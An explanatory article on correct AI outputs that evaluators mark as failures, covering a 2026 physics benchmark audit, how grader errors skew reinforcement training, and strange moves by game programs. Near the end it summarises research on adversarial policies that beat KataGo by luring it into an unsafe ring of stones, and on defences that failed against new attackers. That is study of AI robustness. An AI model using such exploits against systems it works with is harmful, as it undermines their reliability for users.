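# Correct but unfamiliar AI outputs that evaluators mark as failures

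## What does it mean to mark a correct answer as a failure?

A false rejection is a correct output that an evaluator marks as a failure. The evaluator can be a person, a program that checks answers against a list, or a second AI model. The evaluator's verdicts determine how capable a system appears, and developers often train the system on those same verdicts. Human examiners have always made this mistake occasionally, but it matters more once AI systems produce correct answers that look or work in ways nobody expected.

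In one simple physics problem, three identical balls lie touching on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The problem comes from *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark assembled with physics students at Peking University. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the answer key's (√6/18)P, but the benchmark's scoring program gave it zero. Ansari, Sun and colleagues found this case in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit in which physicists rechecked rejected answers.

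The two expressions are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18, about 0.136P. That value is also correct. The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so each lower ball presses on the top one with a force of P/√6. The horizontal part of that force is P/(3√2), which the rope has to balance. The rope pulls each lower ball inward with a force of √3 times its tension, so the tension is P/(3√6).

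Qiu and colleagues allow every equivalent form of an answer, so the benchmark's rules did not call for a zero. Their program rewrites both expressions in a standard form and turns each into a tree, with an operation at every fork and a number or symbol at every tip. It then finds the fewest edits needed to turn the reference tree into the model's tree, and divides that number by the size of the reference tree to get a relative distance d. An answer with d = 0 gets 100 points, one with d above 0 but below 0.6 gets 60 − 100d, and any other answer gets nothing. The scheme is meant to give partial credit for near misses, but it compares the structure of the expressions, so it treats two equal quantities as equal only if the rewriting step gives them the same tree.

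### The four possible outcomes

An output is correct or wrong, and the evaluator accepts it or rejects it.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | Sound verdict | False rejection |
| Output is wrong | False acceptance | Sound verdict |

The technical literature mostly uses the terms "false negative" for a false rejection and "false positive" for a false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic grading, define both as rates. The false rejection rate, FR, is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. The false acceptance rate, FA, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If a model is truly right on a share *a* of the questions, its measured score will on average be

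score = a(1 − FR) + (1 − a)FA.

If an evaluator has a false rejection rate of 10% and never accepts a wrong answer, the highest score a model can get is 90%, even if it makes no mistakes. False rejections and false acceptances can also cancel out. If both rates are 20%, a model that is right half the time scores exactly 50%, which is accurate even though one in five of the evaluator's verdicts is wrong.

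Neither rate gives the chance that a particular rejection is a mistake, because that also depends on how often the model is correct. If the evaluator with the 10% false rejection rate grades 100 answers from a weak model, 20 of them correct, it rejects the 80 wrong answers and 2 of the right ones, so about 2% of its rejections are mistaken. If it grades 100 answers from a strong model, 90 of them correct, it rejects the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, so nearly half of its rejections are mistaken. The evaluator's error rates are the same in both cases, but a rejection is weaker evidence of a wrong answer when the model is usually right.

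Whether a rejected answer was correct depends on the definition of "correct", which Gupta and Joshi note somebody has to choose. If only the final answer counts, a lucky result from bad reasoning is correct, but if the reasoning counts too, accepting that result is a false acceptance.

### Where false rejections come from

The rope answer failed because the checker, the program that compares an output with the key, was too rigid. Gupta and Joshi give a simpler example: a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are equal.

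In other cases the evaluator's reference answer is itself wrong. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems, concerns the apparent angles between four stars and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The answer key gives −√2, but the correct value is 2 − √2. Even a reader who knows no relativity can see that the key is wrong, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and the ratio therefore cannot be negative. Evaluators who use a faulty key will fail correct answers and give credit to any model that makes the same mistake as the key.

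An ambiguous question can cause a correct answer to be marked as a failure even when the answer key is defensible. A problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asks for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two common conventions for spin it uses, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, so a working script saved elsewhere fails.

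Finally, the evaluator may be unable to see why a new answer is right. This happened to the physicist Mario Krenn, whose group built software to design quantum optics experiments. A student used the software to look for a better way to entangle two particles that had never interacted, and it produced a layout that looked nothing like the standard one from 1993. Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The design worked and was simpler than the standard one. Krenn's group checked it instead of discarding it, but an evaluator with a thousand outputs to review probably would not have.

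Only this last cause is fully about unfamiliarity. The physics in the rope answer, for example, was not new. The other causes belong to the same subject because they also put a zero in the record, and the record does not show whether that zero came from a misprint in the key or from an expert who could not imagine that the answer was right. Anyone who wants to know how often evaluators miss good new ideas must first exclude the zeros caused by misprints. Ansari and colleagues classify these cases a little differently, counting a rigid checker as a "grader error" and grouping faulty keys and ambiguous questions as "benchmark errors".

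### Who evaluates

Developers trust human experts more than any other evaluators, and Anthropic describes their judgement as the standard for calibrating automatic methods. But expert judgement is slow and expensive, and a training run may need millions of verdicts.

For mathematics and science, the usual substitute is a program that extracts the final answer from the model's response, tidies the notation and compares the result with an answer key. This is fast and repeatable, but Anthropic lists as a weakness that such programs are "brittle to valid variations", which is why the rope answer was marked wrong. For software, developers use a test suite, which runs the submitted code and checks what it does. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this type, uses real problem reports from Python projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any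 others. A test suite accepts more variety than an answer key because the same behaviour can be coded in different ways, but it still rejects working code if a test requires a detail that the task never mentioned.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often against a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It can grade free prose, but its verdict may change from one run to the next, and its accuracy depends on its instructions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, includes a sample rubric with a scale from 0 to 1. Read literally, the rubric gives only 0.75 to an answer with "slight rewording that does not change meaning", which is a small and presumably accidental false rejection.

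A reward model is a neural network that learns from many human comparisons of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. It needs no reference answer and can score any output. It will probably undervalue whatever the people who made the comparisons failed to appreciate.

### What a verdict does

Developers mainly use verdicts to measure what a model can do, by averaging many of them into a score, and to train the model. The same tasks and graders often serve both purposes. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a market where AI companies buy tasks with graders attached for training and benchmarking. An employee of one supplier guessed that demand for training was 10 to 20 times as large as demand for benchmarking. OpenAI also used one set of graders for both purposes, so a fault in a grader could distort both the measurement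 and the training.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has a language model write several answers to a question and an evaluator gives each one a number, the reward. The model can produce different answers because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and so, implicitly, to every answer it could write. A training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Other answers become less probable, since probabilities must add up to one. The cycle repeats over thousands of questions and, in the words of OpenAI's guide, "the high-reward answers become more likely and the low-reward ones disappear".

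A common version is group-relative training, of which the best-known algorithm is GRPO. It compares each answer with the others that the model wrote to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers the rope question four times, twice as (√6/18)P and twice as the equivalent P/(3√6), and the checker accepts only the first form because it is the one in the key. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update pushes the model away from P/(3√6) exactly as hard as it would from a wrong answer, because the formula uses only the checker's verdict. If the checker had rejected all four, every advantage would be zero and the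 model would learn nothing from the question. Barber and Denain make this general point about GRPO, that there is no signal without a difference in scores.

Some developers also collect the accepted answers and train the model to imitate them. A falsely rejected answer then never reaches the collection.

### What "correct" can rest on

Calling a rejection false requires evidence that the output was correct, and that evidence cannot come from the evaluator whose judgment is in question. Medicine has the same difficulty when researchers assess a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, called the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual assumption that the reference is fully accurate, so every disagreement counts against the new test. If the reference is imperfect, this assumption causes imperfect gold standard bias, which can make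 the new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients.

Games offer a standard independent of expert opinion, because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw whether or not experts like the program's moves. One win is weak evidence that a particular move was good, since the opponent may have blundered later. Showing that the move was good takes many games or a deep analysis of the position.

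In mathematics, a proof can settle whether an answer is correct, as one line of algebra does for the rope. For longer proofs, a computer can check each step in a language such as Lean. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so a person must still confirm that this statement matches the intended problem.

Experiments can test claims about the physical world. Krenn's group first used a separate mathematical analysis to confirm that the strange design would entangle the particles. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University then built it, and Quanta Magazine reports that it worked as intended.

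Where none of these is available, the only remaining check is a second expert review, which is weaker evidence. In the physics audit, two reviewers read 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed about the source of the error in 56 of them, so a third reviewer had to decide. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and OpenAI gives similar advice. This helps catch ambiguous questions and faulty keys, but it offers less protection to new ideas, because experts with the same training can share a blind spot. If Krenn had asked a colleague for a quick opinion on the unrecognisable layout, both might well have concluded that it was wrong.

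## Were the strange moves of game programs really better?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game has become the standard example of a machine's choice that experts took for a blunder and later admired. The move was good, but much of what people now repeat about it is inaccurate, and some other baffling moves by game programs were bad.

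In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners and along the edges. Lee, playing White, had just put a stone on the fourth line from the right edge to claim the area there. AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line, pressing it towards the edge. Go players call this a shoulder hit and normally use it against a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth, it seems to give the opponent a wide strip of secure territory in return for vague influence over the centre.

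Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank who was commenting live in English, did a double take. "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move," he said, according to Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo*. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written during the match, adds that Redmond suspected an error in transmitting the move. The blogger at first thought it looked like a beginner's move. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player relayed a rumour that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, possibly this one. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. These accounts report plenty of doubt, but none reports that a professional concluded after careful thought that the move was wrong.

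Opinion had changed by the next day, when Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo had played an "exquisite" game. Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that the shoulder hit made sense of an earlier AlphaGo move that professionals would normally have saved for much later. Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that Gu Li later helped write DeepMind's official commentary on the match. Gu also lost all three of his online games against an improved AlphaGo that winter.

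### What "one in ten thousand" measured

Most accounts of move 37 include the figure of one in ten thousand. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that this was the chance of a player selecting that move. Many readers instead take it for the odds that the move would work, and the wording in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", does little to prevent this.

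The number came from one of AlphaGo's two kinds of neural network. Silver and colleagues (2016), who described the program in the journal Nature, trained a "policy network" on positions from human games. For any position, it gives each legal move a probability, which is in effect a prediction of how often a human player would choose it. A separate "value network", trained on games that the program had played against itself, estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo combined the two in a search through possible continuations. At each step the search follows the move with the highest total of

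Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the continuations examined so far, P is the policy network's probability, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose an ordinary move has a P of 20% and the shoulder hit has a P of 0.01%. Before the search has tried either, the bonus u is 2,000 times as large for the ordinary move, so the search tries that move first. But the bonus shrinks each time the search tries a move, and Q does not, so an improbable move can overtake a more probable one if its continuations keep turning out well.

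Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable*, reasons that the move needed a very high value to outweigh its low probability, and that this value must have come from self-play because the other parts of the system had learned from human games. Bailey also found nothing in the Nature paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move. Redmond heard from the programmers that move 37, a shoulder hit, had been on the edge of the search, so AlphaGo might well have missed it.

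Humans almost never play absurd moves or brilliant moves that nobody has thought of, so a network that predicts human play gives both a low probability. A probability of one in ten thousand is therefore no evidence of a move's quality.

### Did the move win the game?

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Accounts from the time give this view less support. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states that the move did not win the game and refers to an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game but then played "a few slack moves". The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) also places Lee's trouble in the middle game and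 reports that he was only a few points behind when he resigned.

Lee never felt that he was leading. According to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's own estimate had favoured it from the midpoint of the game, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. The program may have judged the position better than the commentators. But the game lasted 211 moves, so even AlphaGo's estimate puts the turning point well after move 37.

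Later programs offer a better test of the move itself. KataGo, a free Go program that professionals use for study, is far stronger than any human. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis recommends one other exchange of moves first and then the same shoulder hit, so it differs from AlphaGo's choice only in timing.

KataGo's judgement is strong evidence, though not proof. *Analyzing KataGo*, a University of Alberta thesis, pitted the program against an exact solver in endgame positions with known perfect solutions, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. On the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, KataGo's developer discusses a famous Go problem that modern programs all failed. Move 37 was very probably close to the best move available, but there is little reason to believe it decided the game.

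Some of AlphaGo's other moves seemed weak because commentators judged them by the points they gained, while AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin, so half a point counted as much as fifty. In game 1, a professional called its 80th move "slack". Kierulf (2016), in *Four More Games*, wondered whether the program had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining risks. A more extreme case came in 2017, when AlphaGo played a team of five top professionals. According to *AlphaGo*, an online archive of its games, the team tried a trick near the end to gain a point or two, and AlphaGo gave away far more than that because it was so far ahead. A teacher would mark that move as a mistake, though it did not affect the result.

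### Backgammon players had been through this before

Two decades earlier, backgammon had provided a cleaner test of whether a program's odd preferences were right. In backgammon, players race their checkers around a track of 24 numbered points according to rolls of the dice, and a checker standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. After every turn, the training adjusted the network in proportion to the difference between two successive estimates of the outcome:

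error = Y(t + 1) − Y(t).

At the end of the game, the actual result z replaced the next estimate. This result, determined by the rules, was the only outside evaluation the network received.

TD-Gammon's play differed from the experts' from the first move. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves the checker exposed but builds a strong position if the opponent doesn't hit it. TD-Gammon chose splitting, which separates the two checkers at the far end of the board by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

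The program's preference could have been an error. Tesauro reports that its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, where one point is the basic stake. It still chose well because the positions it compared on a given turn were very similar, as were its errors on them, so the errors largely cancelled out.

Players could also check a choice with a rollout. A computer plays the game to the end several thousand times from each candidate move, with different dice, and compares the average results. If the results of single games have a standard deviation of about one point, 5,000 games for each move leave a random error of about 0.02 points in the comparison, small enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

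In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon that showed that slotting was inferior. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995, Tesauro writes, nearly everyone chose splitting, and slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made what looked like the obvious move. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon played two of the 4s the same way but used the other two to advance its rear checkers together from the 21 point to the 17 point, which players traditionally considered a worse defensive position. In a rollout, TD-Gammon's play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point. Because the commentators had all agreed with Sylvester, a second opinion would not have exposed the mistake in 1988.

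Using TD-Gammon's own rollouts to judge its moves is somewhat circular, since a program that misplays a type of position will also misplay it in the simulations. Tesauro answers that even intermediate programs had given reliable rollouts in most normal positions. The tournament results are a more independent check, although he gives no statistics for them.

TD-Gammon was right about these plays but was not the best player overall. It lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991, and a later version lost a 40-game session to Robertie by one point. It still made technical errors in endgames. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, considered its positional judgement far better than his own but said he was better in small technical areas. Evaluators who trusted or distrusted all of its plays would have been wrong about some of them.

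### Poker, chess and what people learned

In poker, one unusual move proves little, because players cannot see each other's cards and a good strategy has to vary its choices. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus, a program that had learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a table over 12 days. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. That average is almost two standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

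Pluribus often made a "donk bet", which means opening a round of betting after ending the previous round by matching an opponent's bet. Players conventionally consider this a mistake. Its play did agree with convention on "limping", or entering a hand by just matching the big blind. Pluribus experimented with limping early in its training but gradually abandoned it, and professionals also advise against it for most positions at the table. The match shows that the strategy as a whole worked, but not how much the donk bets contributed.

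In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn such unfamiliar ideas in chess. They used AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which had learned the game from the rules alone. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that human games did not already contain. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first set.

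The experiment had four participants and no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that the grandmasters improved only because they got used to this type of puzzle. It also defined the correct answer as AlphaZero's answer. Still, if AlphaZero's choices had been arbitrary, studying some of them should not have helped the grandmasters predict others.

The largest study of what people learned from game programs, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of human decisions changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded sequences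 more often, and their new moves were more likely to be good than before.

Because KataGo was the standard for scoring play, a professional who memorised a program's favourite openings would score higher even without understanding them. But the programs have a far better record of winning than the older human theory, so moving closer to their choices probably was an improvement. The change also seems to have made players less bound by habit. The Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz in *Go Lives* that players first expected to copy the programs' patterns, then learned more generally that they could break off almost any standard sequence when the position on the rest of the board justified it.

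### Strange moves that were bad

Lee won game 4 of his match against AlphaGo. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. During the game Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the program's estimate of its chances of winning had stayed at around 70% after the mistake and collapsed only at about move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of moves that looked pointless. There was no hidden plan behind them, though spectators who had learned from game 2 not to trust their first impression had some reason to look for one.

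DeepMind puts the probability of Lee's move 78 at one in ten thousand, the same as for move 37. If AlphaGo searched the move only a little for that reason, its situation was like Redmond's when he saw move 37 three days earlier, because human games had not prepared it for a good move. AlphaGo continued to rate its position as winning, though, while Redmond had reserved judgement.

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Near the end of the first game, in a lost position, it made a rook move that achieved nothing useful, and its operators resigned one move later. Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Kasparov and his team concluded the computer must have calculated, 20 or more moves ahead, that the natural alternative also lost. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug had prevented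 the program from choosing a move, so it had played one at random. The engineers fixed the bug the next day.

Kasparov went on to lose the match. In the second game he resigned a position that analysts later found he could have drawn. Silver suggests that overestimating Deep Blue's foresight played a part. That is hard to establish, although *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form in the match.

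In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's best Go player, faced KataGo with a handicap worth about 18 points. On its second turn of the first game, KataGo made a very unusual move. Morse told Lantz that Shin took this as a sign that the program would try to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He became too defensive, then too aggressive, and lost. He concentrated on his own play in the next two games and won both, the last by 11.5 points. Whether or not the unusual move was good by the standard of perfect play, much of its effect seems to have come from how Shin interpreted it.

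*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) provides the most serious evidence against trusting strong programs. It describes an adversary trained specifically to defeat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A human expert learned the method and repeatedly beat top programs without computer assistance.

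*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Each helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three versions, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Tesauro had described the underlying weakness in 1995. A program that learns only by playing itself may see a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that happens to work within that range. Backgammon's dice reduce the danger by forcing variety, but Go has no dice. When KataGo did not respond to the threat to its ring, a competent amateur who thought the move looked wrong would have been right, and KataGo's record against the world's best players would have been a poor reason to overrule him.

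### Why games can settle the question

The question has an answer in all these cases, good and bad, because the rules decide who wins, whatever the experts think of a move. This also made self-play useful for training. TD-Gammon's final signal came from the end of each game, so training did not penalize a play that every commentator would have rejected, as long as the program won.

AlphaGo might also have won game 2 with the more conventional reply that Redmond had in mind, so the win doesn't show that its move was better. Only a comparison like the backgammon players' rollouts can isolate the effect of one move. The result of a game also depends on who is playing. KataGo's neglect of rings did it no harm against copies of itself, but it lost nearly every game against an opponent that exploited this weakness.

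If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on expert opinion alone, it would practically never have played the shoulder hit. Its policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, gave the move a probability of one in ten thousand. Rewarding the program based on professionals' first reactions might have been even worse, because it would have learned to avoid the move. Experts who had time to study the position might have approved, as many later did, but they would have needed a reason to spend that time on a move that looked like a typing error.

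Tesauro's work comes close to testing this directly. Before TD-Gammon, he built Neurogammon, which learned from recorded expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. A self-play network that received only the raw position matched it after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded concepts from human experts, the self-play network far surpassed Neurogammon. The experts' concepts were useful as inputs, but the program played better when it was not trained to match the experts' choices.

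After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program trained without human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search, so the score does not measure the effect of leaving out human games. Still, the result shows that a program can reach that level without any examples of expert-approved moves.

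## How often is the answer key or the test wrong, and not the model?

Most benchmarks grade models against answers or tests that people wrote in advance, and these can be wrong in a way that the rules of a game cannot. Several teams have now checked them, and audits published in 2026 found faults in between a quarter and well over half of the questions they covered. In physics, where experts traced each failure to its source, very few were due to model errors.

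### Why a strong model's failures mean less

The weak and strong models in the earlier example, with about 2% and nearly half of their rejections mistaken, are two cases of a general formula. If an evaluator with a false rejection rate of FR never accepts a wrong answer, and a model is truly right on a share *a* of the questions, the share of the model's marked failures that are really correct is

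*a* × FR / (*a* × FR + 1 − *a*).

With a false rejection rate of 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Model truly right on | Measured score | Share of its failures that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

Out of 1,000 answers from the strongest of these models, 990 are right. The evaluator rejects about 50 of those along with the 10 wrong ones, so anyone who reads the failures to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be reading correct answers. The score also understates the improvement. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts the model's real mistakes to a tenth, but the recorded failure rate falls only from 14.5% to 6%.

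The formula assumes that false rejections happen to right answers at random. But a wrong answer key rejects the right answer every time, so running the model again does not average the error out. Repeated runs instead make questions with wrong keys easier to find. A model that gets a sound question right four times in five has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing it five times in a row, while a model that knows the right answer will fail a question with a wrong key on every attempt. Auditors who pick questions that a strong model always fails should therefore expect to find many bad keys, and they cannot assume the same share in the rest of the benchmark.

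### The physics audit

The audit that found the rejected rope answer is the most detailed so far. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published it in September 2026. They wanted to understand why physicists reported that AI models were very useful in their work when the same models scored poorly on physics benchmarks.

GPT-5.6-Sol answered 502 questions from four benchmarks, whose own evaluators rejected 250 of its answers. Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejections and labelled each one as a grader error, a benchmark error or, if the question and key were sound and the answer was wrong, a model error. The final count was 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 12 model errors, so the model was clearly at fault in about 5% of its recorded failures.

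The audit used a different procedure for two other benchmarks because verdicts on individual questions were not available. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, regardless of the model's answers. They found 51 defective questions and 7 sound ones that the model got wrong. Adding these to the 250 rejections gives the audit's total of 308 cases, of which 194 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 19 were model errors. Not all of the 58 added cases are known to be rejections, so the 250 are the better basis for estimating how often a recorded failure was mistaken.

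The team then corrected the grading, removed or repaired the defective questions, and retested GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores below are its averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

| Benchmark | Questions, before → after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
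| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Scores rose for different reasons on different benchmarks. On PHYBench, removing the 13 defective questions could have lifted the score only to about 30%. Nearly all the rest of the rise came from replacing the program that compares expression trees with an AI judge that recognises equivalent answers. PRISM-Physics had a similarly rigid checker. It gave zero to a four-part answer about a diver sinking through water, although the reviewer wrote, "The two responses are identical." These two benchmarks account for 88 of the 95 grader errors.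 UGPhysics, which already used an AI judge as a backup, had only three.

The physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam are the opposite case, because the model's higher score depends almost entirely on whether the auditors were right to throw out 86 questions. Its original score amounts to about 95 right answers out of 202. If all 95 were among the 116 questions that remained, the model would have scored 82% on them, slightly more than it actually did.

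The wording of CritPt's questions explains little of the gap. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before anyone repaired them. Even if it had failed all 14 unaudited questions, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. The official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own. Some official answers may be wrong, or the official checker may be too strict, but an outsider cannot tell which. Some of the auditors' answers may also be wrong, since a single reviewer handled each question and could use AI tools. Anthropic separately reached a similar result. Ansari and colleagues report that the company had experts correct 31 CritPt questions, after which its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

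Faulty grading can also put models in the wrong order. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol with 26.5%. After correction, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol narrowly first. The original ranking seems to have mainly reflected which models used notation the checker could parse.

Questions that nobody can pass also narrow the gaps between models' scores. The team tested six models on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and each model's original score was between 60% and 65% of its corrected one. Since all six lost roughly the same proportion, the best model lost the most points. Correction added 31 points to GPT-5.6-Sol's score but only 15 to the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model.

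### How far the physics results reach

For PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on all five attempts, which overrepresents questions with wrong answer keys for the reason given above. For PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had only one attempt at each question, and the auditors still found just one model error among 96 rejections.

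The auditors used the label "benchmark error" whenever the question or answer key was faulty, whatever the model had answered, so the label does not show that the model was right. Only the 95 grader errors, 38% of the 250 rejections, are false rejections by definition.

Some of the benchmark errors also clearly involve correct answers marked as wrong. One UGPhysics question concerns a particle that a spring pulls back to its resting position against friction. Critical damping is the least friction that stops the particle from swinging past that position. The question is whether the particle can ever get back faster with less friction, and the key's answer is no. But a critically damped particle released from rest only creeps towards the resting position, while a less damped one swings through it, so the model's "yes" was correct.

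Other questions have no right answer. One PRISM-Physics question offers three choices for how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gives no distance or speed. The answer key gives 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly replied that the information given wasn't enough to determine the answer, though this reveals little about how well it can do physics.

The reviewers' judgement is another source of uncertainty. Of the 56 cases in which two reviewers disagreed, 34 were about whether to blame the question or the checker, which doesn't affect the number of model errors. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is more than the 12 model errors in the final count, so the third reviewer's decisions mattered a good deal. Still, if all 22 had gone against the model, its errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or about 14%. The reviewers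 also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed some of them in the same direction.

The corrected scores are not strictly comparable with the originals because the question sets differ. The new grading also relies on an AI judge, which can make mistakes, such as accepting wrong answers.

### The mistakes that remained

After all the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these questions, and few of the examples they describe involve ignorance of physics.

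Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. One problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are whole numbers that correct for double counting in quantum field theory. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. In a problem about the interference of light from a sodium lamp, the model used the one wavelength that the question excluded in all four attempts.

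In other cases the model overlooked a possibility the question allowed. For example, it accepted a claim that a material was superconducting, even though the question allowed for electrons being unable to move between atoms, which makes superconductivity impossible.

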